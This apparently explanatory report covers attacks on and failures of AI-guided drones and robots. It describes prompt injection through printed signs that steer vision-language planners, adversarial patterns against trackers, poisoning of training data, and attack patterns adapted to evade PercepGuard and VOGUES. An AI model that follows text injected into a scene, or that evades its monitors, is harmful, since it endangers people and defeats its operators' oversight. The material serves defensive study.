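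Researchers have built similar attacks against robots. Samarakoon and colleagues cite TrojanRobot, which plants hidden behaviour in a robot arm's controller during training and later triggers it with a physical pattern. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes an attack on an earlier step, the model that generates training videos for other robots. Altered images made that model produce dangerous demonstrations in response to safe requests, and the results could get past checks on the finished dataset. Neither study concerns power lines, so the insulator case is plausible but has not been tested directly.

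Checking a random sample of labels by hand is an unreliable way to find a small number of poisoned images. If ten of 10,000 training images are poisoned and a second person checks a random 500, each poisoned image has a 5% chance of being in the sample. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The company would do better to record who supplied each image and check every image from a supplier with an interest in the result. It can also have a person look at all images of the parts whose failure would do most harm, whatever the model reports.

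### Do laboratory attacks work outdoors?

Many engineers suspect that these attacks depend on controlled conditions, and much of the research does take place in simulation. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several recent attacks that researchers had tested only in simulation and a few they had tested on real robots or in physical scenes.

**Distance** limits these attacks. On a camera with 3,840 pixels across a 70-degree view, a pattern one metre wide spans about 137 pixels at 20 metres but only 27 at 100 metres. In tests with a smartphone camera, FlyTrap worked well up to 20 metres, and some umbrellas still had an effect at 30 to 40 metres. Consumer drones usually follow people from within 20 metres, so the limit gives them little protection. A police drone high above a street is harder to attack, although a zoom lens that lets officers read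 a number plate will also enlarge an attacker's pattern. Models can also misread small or blurred text. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) excluded such errors by feeding the words of its signs directly to the models, and therefore treats its success rates as upper bounds.

FlyTrap's success also fell gradually as the umbrella pointed further from the camera, and the attack tolerated an aiming error of roughly 10 degrees. A person targeting one drone can aim that accurately, but probably not in a strong wind.

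There is less evidence on **weather**. Burbano and colleagues used software to add a rain effect to their images, and signs aimed at GPT-4o still worked in 72% of landing cases and 80% of police car searches. The effect doesn't reproduce wet paper, drops on the lens or a sign flapping in the wind, so real rain could reduce these rates further. But bad weather also makes ordinary detection worse, which could help an attacker.

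**Motion** can hinder or help an attacker. A moving camera's view keeps changing, so a pattern designed for one view can fail on the next. When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate landing sign for each image, the success rate rose to 84% on those images but fell to 48% on new ones. Designing signs for many images at once solved much of this problem, with success rates of 73% on the images used in the design and 71% on new ones. In FlyTrap, motion helped the attacker because each wrong movement brought the camera closer to the pattern.

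The objection is strongest regarding **knowledge of the model**. Chang and colleagues added faint noise to images to control a Qwen model, which worked in 94% of cases when they optimised only for success. Versions of the attack worked in at most 14% of cases on InternVL and about 1% on GPT-4o. FlyTrap's patterns also transferred poorly from one tracker to another. An attacker who buys the same drone may be able to extract its model, but that takes skill.

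Readable text is different because models from different companies all learn to read. The notes used by Samarakoon and colleagues required no optimisation, so anyone with a printer could make one. The most effective note succeeded in 80% of trials on average across the three models. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable cameras, found that text worked best when it fitted the scene and when the model had to make a decision, such as which way to go, as a drone's planner constantly does.

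The objection is therefore somewhat reassuring for owners of ordinary camera drones, because an attacker would need a pattern suited to the drone's particular tracker. It is much less reassuring for anyone who wants a vision-language model to choose where a drone lands. Few organisations appear to use the models this way yet, which probably reduces the present danger more than distance or weather does.

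### Training on attacks

A developer can generate attack patterns during training and teach the model the correct answer for each. Training then alternates between finding the most harmful pattern for the current model and adjusting the model to resist it. This takes much more computing time and protects mainly against the kinds of pattern the developer included. Xie and colleagues knew of no such training designed for trackers, where the attacker changes the size of the box around the target instead of its label. To defend against attacks that use signs, the training set would also have to contain genuine warnings, or the model might learn to ignore all text.

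### Agreement between frames and sensors

Some defences check whether successive frames are consistent with each other. PercepGuard examines the shape and movement of the tracker's bounding box over ten frames and raises an alarm if they don't fit a pedestrian. VOGUES compares the tracker's output with that of a separate person detector and a pose estimator. Xie and colleagues tested both defences on recorded video, first with the basic umbrella pattern and then with patterns designed to evade each defence.

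| What the video shows | PercepGuard alarms | VOGUES alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| Basic attack pattern | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Pattern designed to avoid the defence | 2.8% | 52.4% |

VOGUES raised more alarms for an ordinary umbrella than for the adapted attack. An operator who lowered its sensitivity enough to avoid false alarms from umbrellas would therefore miss most attacks. PercepGuard looked useful until the attacker adapted, so developers should test a defence against someone who knows about it.

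All these checks use the same camera. A rangefinder offers more independent evidence, because a printed pattern can shrink the box but can't change the time light takes to travel to the umbrella and back. In the earlier example, the box would imply a distance of 12 metres, while the rangefinder would measure 4. Even if the drone couldn't determine which was right, it could still keep a set distance from every object. A rangefinder would also help with landing signs, since it can detect debris on a roof regardless of any sign, but it can't identify whether a car belongs to the police. As with satellite navigation, sound or radio interference with the sensor could weaken this check.

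### Separating signs from orders

The simplest defence against attacks that use signs is to add a sentence to the model's standing instructions telling it to ignore text in the scene. Samarakoon and colleagues found that this cut the attack success rate to 0.3% on Gemini but only to 6.7% on GPT-4o. Asking the same model to check its plan in a separate query cut the rate to 2.9% on Gemini and 4.1% on GPT-4o. Software that found all text in the image and painted over it stopped every attack.

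A hazardous materials team may need its drone to read the placard on a tanker, so painting over text would be a poor choice. Chang and colleagues instead use one model to extract the text, a second to judge whether it is a legitimate safety cue, and a third to write the plan. With this method, most of the models they tested followed over 90% of helpful text, and misleading text succeeded at most about 3% of the time. The extra queries take time, and an attacker could try to write a misleading sign that the second model accepts as legitimate.

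For many jobs, a drone could use a simpler separation between reading text and controlling flight. For example, one model could read a placard and send the words to firefighters, while a different program with no access to the text sets the route.

### Permitted actions and human confirmation

Ordinary software can restrict a planner to a fixed list of actions, such as hold, climb, return or fly to a point inside the approved area. The software rejects anything else, so a planner misled by a sign can't switch off the drone's motors in flight. A simple safety controller can enforce the same limits on the drone's movements.

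Limiting a vehicle to a list of allowed actions doesn't stop an attacker from making it choose the wrong one. "Proceed" was a normal action for the robot car in the CHAI tests, and a drone's list has to include landing. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) uses the term safety-compliant mission hijacking for attacks that change a robot's task while obeying its safety rules. It also describes false but plausible warnings that keep a robot stopped. For example, a ground robot carrying a gas detector towards a leak might wait at a fake warning sign without breaking any rule.

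Human confirmation helps in some of these cases. A remote operator who sees the camera image will probably notice a large sign on a roof and question it. The confirmation request should therefore include the image as well as the model's explanation, which may sound reasonable because it repeats the sign. However, the operator may not be able to read the sign, since Burbano and colleagues found that signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked.

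Human confirmation takes time, and people who approve many routine requests tend to stop checking them closely. If a drone asks for confirmation ten times on a 200-second flight and waits 5 seconds for each answer, the flight takes 25% longer. It makes more sense to ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as landing away from base or switching to follow another target.

Emergency landings are difficult because the drone may have lost its link or have only seconds of battery left. An agency can prepare by approving several landing sites along each route before the flight. The drone then flies to the nearest one it can reach and checks for obstacles with a rangefinder, so the language model doesn't have to choose where to land.

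## Failures of automation without an attacker

A drone can get into serious trouble even when every signal is genuine and nobody is interfering. For example, a drone with a maximum airspeed of 15 metres per second might be flying into a 12-metre-per-second wind and moving over the ground at 2 metres per second. Its airspeed is then 14 metres per second, only 1 below its maximum, although the pilot sees it barely moving.

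The pilot may think the drone has plenty of speed left and steer it sideways at 6 metres per second while it continues forward. Speeds at right angles combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so the drone would need √(14² + 6²), or 15.2 metres per second, which is more than it can reach. If the wind rises to 16 metres per second, it blows the drone backwards even at full power. Sheh and colleagues warn that a complex manoeuvre near these limits can make a drone lose control. A pilot standing nearby might see the drone leaning hard into the wind, but a remote operator often can't, because most camera mounts keep the picture level.

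Wind also changes how long it takes to get home. At full speed with the same wind behind it, the drone covers a kilometre in 37 seconds. Flying back against it at 3 metres per second over the ground takes 333 seconds. A battery warning based only on the distance home would come much too late.

### Taking back control

Pilots may miss this kind of change when the screen looks familiar. Suppose a fire department replaces drones that drifted in the wind with a model that has the same controls but holds still. Pilots of the old drones noticed a rising wind because they had to keep correcting for it, and the department's rule was to land when that became difficult. The new model makes those corrections itself, so pilots following the old rule get no warning before the drone runs out of power to resist the wind.

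Sheh and colleagues recommend training and new procedures even when the interface stays the same. The department may see no need for new training, since a familiar interface usually reduces mistakes. Some drones estimate the wind speed and warn the pilot near the aircraft's limits, but a busy pilot may miss the warning. The department could instead set a rule based on the remaining speed, such as turning back when less than 4 metres per second is left.

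A sensor failure can also return control to the pilot without warning. If the drone loses satellite positioning and has no other way to stay in place, the wind carries it away. The pilot then has to correct for a strong wind immediately, perhaps for the first time in months.

Most of the evidence on how long people take to regain control from automation comes from cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control at 70 miles per hour, with no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was 4.6 seconds when drivers had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Regaining steady control takes longer than touching the wheel. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise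 their steering.

If the drone drifts at an average of 6 metres per second, half the speed of the wind, it travels about 37 metres in 6.1 seconds. The car studies give only a rough estimate of the delay, because a remote operator can't feel the aircraft move, may be watching a different aircraft, and so may need longer than a driver. They are a poor guide to how often the delay would cause a crash, because a drone in open sky has much more room to drift than a car has in its lane.

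### Hover, return, land or continue

A hill, a steel door or a flat battery in the controller can break the command link, as can jamming. Nobody can then take control of the drone until the link is restored. The drone follows its preset response, which may be to hover, return, land or continue its route. "Return" usually means climbing to a preset height, flying straight to the launch point and landing there.

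| | Building search | Power-line inspection | Chemical release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | The link may come back if the pilot moves closer, but the battery is draining | Safe only while the drone can hold its position beside the wires | The drone stays in the cloud, which may damage it or catch fire |
| Return | The drone may climb into the ceiling | The drone may climb into a wire above it | The drone may carry contamination back to the crew |
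| Land | Searchers can often recover the drone, but it may block a stairway | The drone may come down in a river or on a road | The drone may be lost where nobody can enter |
| Continue | The drone goes deeper into the building with nobody watching | The drone may regain the link beyond the next hill | The drone keeps taking readings that nobody receives |

If a drone loses its link inside a building, the best response is probably to retrace its route to the last place where the link worked. To do this, the drone must be able to track its own movement without satellites. A drone inspecting a power line should first back away from the wires without changing height. It can then climb and return, or continue along a route that the company has already checked for obstacles.

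Neither "return" nor "land" is a good default at a chemical release. A drone's rotors can stir up contaminated dust, and some of it may stick to the aircraft. If the drone flies back to its launch point, it brings that dust to people who may have taken off their protective suits. The team can set the return point inside its decontamination area, where people in suits can wash the drone. The route back should also avoid the cloud and the people downwind. Hot motors and damaged batteries can ignite gas, so if the gas might be flammable, the team needs equipment certified for flammable atmospheres or has to keep the drone outside the cloud.

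The drone also has to decide how long to wait for the link:

longest safe hover = battery time left − time to get home − reserve

Suppose the drone is a kilometre away with 10 minutes of battery left and a 3-minute reserve. In still air it needs 67 seconds to get home, so it can hover for nearly 6 minutes. Against the 12-metre-per-second wind it can hover for only 87 seconds. A fixed two-minute wait would be safe in still air but would use part of the reserve in that wind.

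During the response to the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in Japan, two uncrewed vehicles ended up where nobody could easily retrieve them. In June a small T-Hawk drone made an emergency landing on the roof of the Unit 2 reactor building. The ground robot Quince worked inside the same building, trailing a communication cable because radio signals don't pass well through thick concrete. In October the cable failed during a mission on the upper floors, and the operators had to leave the robot behind. Nagatani, Kiribayashi and colleagues (2013) describe these missions in *Emergency Response to the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants Using Mobile Rescue Robots*.

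Quince stopped without hurting anyone, but an abandoned robot can block a corridor that the next robot needs, and any readings it has not sent may be lost. A team should therefore decide before the mission how much it is willing to lose, and send readings back continuously while the link works.

No single response suits every drone in a fleet, or even every part of one flight. A drone that flies across a town, enters a warehouse and comes out again needs at least two settings. The operator has to choose them in advance and check that the drone switches between them at the right place.

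### Motors off at 66 metres

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, which can weigh up to 82 pounds (37 kilograms), takes off, flies and lands by itself. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) describes two crashes at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024. One MK30 had finished a practice delivery and returned to its landing pad when it switched off its motors while still 217 feet (66 metres) up. Four minutes later, another did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). An object falls 66 metres in under four seconds, so a remote operator had almost no chance to intervene.

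A false height reading triggered the accident. The MK30 used lidar, which measures distance by timing pulses of light, to measure its height above the ground. The software took the false reading to mean that the drone had landed, so it shut down the motors. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the finding of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates aviation accidents. It gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update".

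The cause of the sensor errors is less clear. Claims Journal, citing NTSB documents, reports that the update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain, and it describes light rain at the time. But the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, according to *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, an article in the aviation magazine FLYING. A light shower could have missed the nearest weather station, though this is a guess. In both accounts, the new software was involved.

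The previous model, the MK27, had two metal switches underneath that closed when they touched the ground. Amazon left these switches off the MK30. According to one of Claims Journal's unnamed sources, the MK27's software registered a landing only if at least two of its three sensors indicated one. If that is right, a false lidar reading alone could not have shut down an MK27, because both switches would still have been open.

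Suppose each sensor gives a false landing signal once in 1,000 flights, independently of the others. A drone with one sensor would shut down by mistake once in 1,000 flights, while a drone using the two-out-of-three rule would do so about 3 times in a million. The improvement would be smaller in practice because real sensors are not fully independent. For example, mud could jam both switches at once.

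Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented the crashes. It said the MK30 was safer than earlier models and had other ways to do what the switches did. Amazon is right that a drone doesn't need those particular switches, since a barometer, for example, can easily distinguish 66 metres from zero. But on 16 December nothing on either aircraft stopped the false reading from shutting down the motors.

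Amazon paused its flights in January 2025. It cited dust in Arizona that could also disturb height readings, and said the crashes were not the main reason. On 12 March the FAA approved changes, including to the height-sensing system. Amazon says the drone now combines several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading can't cause an accident.

### An emergency landing on a cart

Amazon also tested what it calls a safe contingent landing, the MK30's response to unexpected obstacles and aircraft. The drone switches to vertical flight and scans the ground for a clear place to land. On 21 February 2025, staff in Pendleton put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, as it was supposed to, but hit the cart.

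The drone came to rest on the ground, then took off again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the probable cause as the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. Amazon reported no mechanical fault before the accident. The software's first response, to move away from the aircraft above, was reasonable, but the check for obstacles below did not prevent the collision. The drone also lacked an effective way to detect that it had hit something and should stay on the ground. The report doesn't explain the second takeoff or describe a fix.

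The test was designed to be difficult, and testing at a closed site is meant to find such failures. The same response worked better in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, when an MK30 cut through an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's garden. FLYING reports that the drone then made a safe contingent landing and nobody was hurt.

### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident occurred on October 1* (2025) reproduces the NTSB's narratives, which give an unusually clear timeline.

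| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | A construction crew raises the crane |
| 09:47 | The first drone takes off on its delivery |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves on a similar route |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

The planned route was about 200 feet (61 metres) above the ground, and the crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet. If both figures were exact, the drones would have cleared the boom by less than a metre. The operator thought they struck it at 150 to 165 feet. The second drone's records show that it descended from 200 feet to 60 in its last four seconds, but it is unclear whether it began descending before the collision.

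The trigger was a change in the surroundings after the morning scan. Amazon's crews scanned twice a day, and the next scan was due around midday, so a new crane could stand on a route for several hours before anyone recorded it. The software followed a route that had been clear at 06:58. The drone's own obstacle detection should have been a second safeguard. The weather was good, with calm wind and 10 miles of visibility according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of the agency's records. Investigators have not publicly explained why neither drone avoided the boom.

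The second collision looks easier to prevent. The second drone departed more than seven minutes after the first drone's flight data ended. A rule that closes a route whenever a drone on it unexpectedly stops transmitting would have kept the second one on the ground. The rule would cause some unnecessary delays, because a drone can stop transmitting for harmless reasons, but a delivery company can tolerate a late package.

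Amazon said an internal review had found no fault in its systems, and it added visual inspections for moving obstructions, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*. More inspections shorten the time a new crane can go unnoticed, but the crane in Tolleson took at most half an hour to raise. Amazon's finding may be correct if it means only that every component worked as designed, but then the design was inadequate because it relied on a map of obstacles that could be hours old. The NTSB and FAA both opened investigations, Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation* reported that week.

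### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements flew a holiday show with 500 small drones over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Some drones collided soon after takeoff and fell. One weighing about a kilogram hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest and seriously injured him.

A setup error triggered the failure. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), which covers the agency's later findings, reports that someone set the show's centre about 5 metres from its correct position. The software therefore assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several paths crossed during takeoff. When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change. Two drones did not fly because of technical problems, but it is unclear whether these were the two that missed the change.

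The show's heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, which moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. In Orlando, according to WDBO, the misalignment moved the flight area about 18 metres closer to the audience.

A geofence, a software boundary that drones should not cross, could have limited the damage. Twelve days before the show, Sky Elements had reduced the gap between the flight area and this boundary from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot's laptop still used 5 metres. A stray drone could therefore travel further before reaching the boundary, and the wrong heading had already moved the boundary towards the audience.

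NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* adds that the crew had not sent the file containing the final flight paths. It also reports that about five drones would not accept their launch data, and that the crew connected the whole fleet to the network only about five minutes before the show. A restart then cleared the remaining faults on all but two drones.

After the collisions, the pilot decided that continuing the show was safer than pausing it, which would have left hundreds of drones in the air, each needing a safe way down. The remaining drones landed without further trouble. The operator recovered about 42 of the affected drones and police recovered one, while five probably fell into the lake.

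The NTSB gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to place the centre of the show over the launch site. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check the settings. If a pilot makes a serious setup error at one show in 100 and an independent checker catches nine out of ten, the rate of uncaught errors falls to one show in 1,000. The checker has to compare the settings with the launch site, because reading them from the pilot's laptop would only confirm what the pilot entered.

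Software could do part of this check. Each drone calculates its own position from satellite signals, so a program can compare all 500 positions with the planned grid. Even an ordinary receiver's error is well below 5 metres, and averaging hundreds of positions cancels most of the random error. The program could then block the launch until the crew had corrected the mismatch.

Sky Elements has since allowed more time for setup, expanded its pilot training and required a chief pilot or second-in-command to verify the preparations. These changes address the missing check and the time pressure, but a tired supervisor can still approve a wrong setting.

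### Robotaxis in a power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Some driverless taxis operated by Alphabet's Waymo stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on. Others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to go around them. Fortune (2025) reports that Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

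Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, as human drivers in California are supposed to do. Occasionally, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm its decision. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed and some cars waited for an answer, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

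Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of traffic lights that went out. That is plausible, since human drivers also struggle at large junctions with no signals. But a stopped robotaxi makes gridlock worse, and the cars needed more help just when traffic was hardest to manage.

Each car's request was probably sensible, but there was no safeguard for many cars making the same request at once. A car could, for example, clear the junction and park before waiting for an answer. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo said it would update its fleet's software to handle power cuts better. If the cars ask for confirmation less often, they will block fewer junctions, but people will also catch fewer of their mistakes.

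### One supervisor and twenty vehicles

A company can easily underestimate how many supervisors it needs. Suppose one person looks after 20 vehicles, and each needs two minutes of help an hour. This adds up to 40 minutes of work, so the supervisor has 20 minutes to spare. If the calls arrive at random and each takes two minutes, queueing theory gives:

average wait = *u* × *t* / (2 × (1 − *u*))

Here *u* is the share of time the supervisor is busy (two-thirds) and *t* is the length of a call. The average wait is 2 minutes, which is tolerable for a parked robot.

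If all 20 vehicles call at once, the supervisor helps them one after another. The last vehicle waits 38 minutes, and the average wait is 19 minutes. A drone that took off with a 40-minute battery and was last in line would have to land before its turn came.

To limit the longest wait to two minutes, the company would need ten supervisors. In a normal hour, each would have only four minutes of work. Few companies will pay for that, and people with so little to do may be slow to respond when a call comes.

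Sharing supervisors between cities can shorten waits without hiring more supervisors. Suppose ten cities with 100 vehicles each share 50 supervisors, and each call takes two minutes. If every vehicle in one city calls at once and no others do, each supervisor takes two calls and the last vehicle waits 2 minutes. If each city instead had its own five supervisors, the last vehicle would wait 38 minutes. Sharing helps much less if a software fault affects all ten cities at once.

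The order in which a supervisor answers calls matters too. Stanford CIS describes robotaxis blocking one another in San Francisco, where particular cars may have to be moved first to clear the others. If car A blocks cars B and C, a supervisor who answers B and C first spends four minutes on cars that still can't move. Software that treats every car separately won't detect this, so the supervisor needs a map showing which car is blocking which.

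A supervisor of several drones should first help the one with the least time left. The others need a fallback that is safe without help, such as flying to an approved landing site while they still have enough battery.

### A different vehicle after repair

Some vehicles gradually learn to compensate for wear. For example, if a motor on such a drone weakens and produces 10% less thrust, the drone's computer learns to send that motor a command about 11% stronger, because 0.9 × 1.11 is roughly 1, and the drone flies as it did when new.

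If the computer later fails, a technician may install an identical one with the factory settings, which don't account for the weak motor. At first the drone may tilt slightly, but the autopilot will correct this within moments, so a short hover near the workshop may not reveal the problem. The problem becomes more serious in a strong wind or with a heavy load, when the drone needs nearly all its thrust and the software has little room to correct.

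Sheh and colleagues warn that tests after a repair often omit such conditions, even though the learned settings may matter most in them. They recommend saving what the vehicle has learned and moving it to the replacement computer. This works only if someone made a copy before the failure and the new computer can use it. Otherwise the vehicle needs time to relearn, and the operator should keep it away from people and obstacles until it has passed a test near its limits.

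A technician can also make the opposite mistake, replacing the weak motor but keeping the old settings. The computer will then drive the new motor too hard until it adjusts. A repair record should therefore list both the parts and the learned settings. The pilot also needs to know about the repair, because the drone may respond differently even though its identification number and controls are the same.

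### Compared with human error

People also crash vehicles, so the number of automated failures means little without a human rate for the same work. The best data are for robotaxis. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared the company's driverless cars with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The exact percentage is very uncertain because such crashes are rare, but the comparison is strong evidence that the cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do.

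The crash comparison is of little use for understanding the power cut, because a car that blocks a junction without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash. A useful comparison would measure how long human drivers and automated cars each block traffic, including ambulances and fire engines. One advantage of human drivers is that they don't all have to wait for an answer from the same office.

Much less data is available for delivery drones. FLYING reports that Amazon passed 100 deliveries in 2023 and had published no newer total by November 2025, so outsiders can't calculate a rate from the known crashes. The MK30's test crashes also shouldn't be combined with accidents on customer flights, since Amazon deliberately makes the tests hard. Amazon aims to make 500 million deliveries a year by 2030, which would mean 500 crashes a year at one crash per million deliveries. Whether that would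 be acceptable depends on how many people the drones hit and how many people delivery vans would have injured carrying the same packages.

The Orlando accident is hard to classify as either human error or software failure, because a person entered the wrong settings and software applied them to hundreds of drones without detecting the conflict. Counting it only as human error would make automation look safer than it is. A second person also needed to check the launch site, which would be missed if the accident were counted only as a software failure.

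## Telling attacks from malfunctions and recovering in flight

A drone inspecting a power line might suddenly turn 30 degrees to the left for several reasons. An attacker may be sending it false satellite signals. Its compass may be failing, or the steel of a pylon may be disturbing the compass. Its obstacle-detection software may also have misclassified a shadow as a cable, an ordinary error for a learned model. The operator sees the same turn in every case, but the right response depends on the cause.

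If the satellite position is false, ordering the drone home could send it somewhere else, so the operator should switch off satellite navigation and warn anyone flying nearby. If the compass is faulty, the satellite position is still good, and the drone can use a spare compass or land for repair. If the model made a mistake, the operator can steer by hand, but other drones with the same software may make the same mistake at the next pylon. Landing at once isn't always the cautious choice, because the attacker may capture the drone, as Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*.

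### Staff who expect odd behaviour

Sheh and colleagues argue that unexplained behaviour in AI systems makes intrusions harder to notice. Security staff look for unusual activity, which is hard to spot if a system often behaves oddly or changes as it learns. When a vehicle takes a strange route, the operator may not know whether the software made a mistake or had information the operator lacks.

A police drone on patrol might skip the same car park three nights in a row because someone has used a stolen login to change its route. If the drone has often skipped places for no clear reason, the team may blame the AI instead. An insider could exploit this habit by blaming AI for suspicious activity, even on a system that has no AI.

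Sheh and colleagues offer no data on how often this happens, but it is plausible. The airline crews who turned down a collision alarm they thought was faulty behaved similarly. A drone team can partly protect itself by not recording "the AI" as a cause until someone has checked. In the car park case, checking the login records would take a few minutes.

### Two kinds of explanation

Sheh and colleagues call an AI system transparent if people can work out how it reached a decision, with reasonable time and resources and in enough detail to act on, and opaque if they can't. Most systems fall in between. A short program that holds a drone's height is close to transparent, and a large learned model is close to opaque. A transparent program can still be opaque to a fire department if the vendor won't share the code.

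They also distinguish "the" explanation for a decision, which reflects how the system made it, from "an" explanation, which merely fits what the system did. Suppose a ground robot drives past five stop signs, all of them faded and partly hidden by branches. The robot could be missing the signs because they are faded or because their edges are hidden. If the owner repaints the signs but the branches were the real cause, the robot will keep driving past them.

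Infinitely many explanations can fit any finite set of decisions. Sheh and colleagues warn that many products sold as "explainable AI" can provide only explanations that fit the decisions in this way. They name as examples LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output.

The difference matters most when someone has to find the root cause of a failure. If a transparent program misses a cable, an engineer may find that it discards any line less than 2 pixels wide. On the 3,840-pixel camera described earlier, a 2-centimetre cable appears narrower than that beyond about 27 metres. The engineer then knows at what distance the program will fail and can change the rule or keep the drone closer to the cable.

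When an opaque model fails, developers often add the failed cases to its training data. Suppose a model misses cables in 20 images, then detects them all after retraining. This proves very little, because the training data now includes the correct answers for those images. Sheh and colleagues add that nobody can be sure what else the model still misses or whether retraining has caused new errors.

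Testing on new images gives better evidence, but it takes many images. If the retrained model finds the cable in all 100 new images, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that miss rate would pass about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰). Showing with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one cable in 1,000 takes about 3,000 new images without a miss. Even then, the result applies only to similar cables, weather and light. The developer also has to repeat the old tests to check whether retraining caused new errors.

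### Is there only one true explanation?

Sheh and colleagues write that only one explanation reflects a system's underlying decision process, and that an observer cannot tell whether a given explanation is that one. Both claims look too strong given recent work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside learned models.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different circuits, or parts of a network, could each reproduce the same behaviour with no error. A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations. These were small networks with simple tasks, but Yavuz (2026) found something similar in ordinary language models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*

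Yavuz asked three models questions that needed an intermediate step. For instance, to get from *The Lion King* to Scar, a model first had to identify Simba. Overwriting 12 chosen neurons with their values from the simpler question made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, the 12 neurons included two non-overlapping groups that could each cause the change alone, so neither group was the only possible cause.

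The choice of method also affects the explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) analysed one small language model, GPT-2, on one task with thousands of defensible combinations of settings. In 73% of cases, two combinations chosen at random led to different statements about how the model worked. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to its early layers, and the second most common to its late layers. Some of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale held size constant and asked only which part of the model was responsible, 27% of pairs still disagreed.

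A neural network reaches each decision through one particular calculation, so in a literal sense each decision has one true account. But that account may be millions of multiplications long, and several shorter accounts may describe the decision equally well.

An investigator can still rule out bad explanations by changing something and checking whether the result matches what the explanation predicts. If the robot stops at a faded sign once someone cuts back the branches, fading alone did not cause its earlier failure to stop. The check has to fit the claim being tested. In another of Yavuz's tests, switching off 12 neurons weakened a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, which suggested that those neurons stored the answer. But replacing their values with values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, so they probably carried a general signal.

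The practical warning from Sheh and colleagues is therefore better supported than their theory. Even tools that intervene inside a model can produce contradictory explanations, so an agency shouldn't accept a vendor's explanation of a crash just because it fits. All these experiments used small networks or language models, and drone vision could behave differently.

### Adding up small residuals

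Detecting a problem doesn't require an explanation of it. The outlier test described earlier checks each gap between reading and prediction on its own, so a slow drift can pass it indefinitely. A running sum, which engineers call CUSUM, adds these residuals up:

new sum = max(0, old sum + *r* − *b*)

Here *r* is the latest residual and *b* is an allowance for ordinary noise. If the sum passes a threshold *h*, the detector raises an alarm and resets the sum to zero. With an allowance of 0.2 metres, residuals of 0.5, −0.3, 0.9 and 0.4 metres give sums of 0.3, 0, 0.7 and 0.9. A second sum uses −*r* to detect drift in the opposite direction.

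In the earlier example, a hovering drone received five satellite readings a second, with ordinary noise of about 1 metre. A false drift of 0.5 metres per second produced a steady residual of 0.28 metres. The table shows roughly how a running sum with an allowance of 0.2 and a threshold of 30 would respond.

| False drift | Average residual | Average change in the sum per reading | Average time to an alarm | Position error by then |
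|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.20 | 180 hours (a false alarm) | None |
| 1 m/s | 0.56 m | +0.36 | 17 seconds | 17 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.28 m | +0.08 | 1 minute | 32 m |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.11 m | −0.09 | 50 minutes | 600 m |

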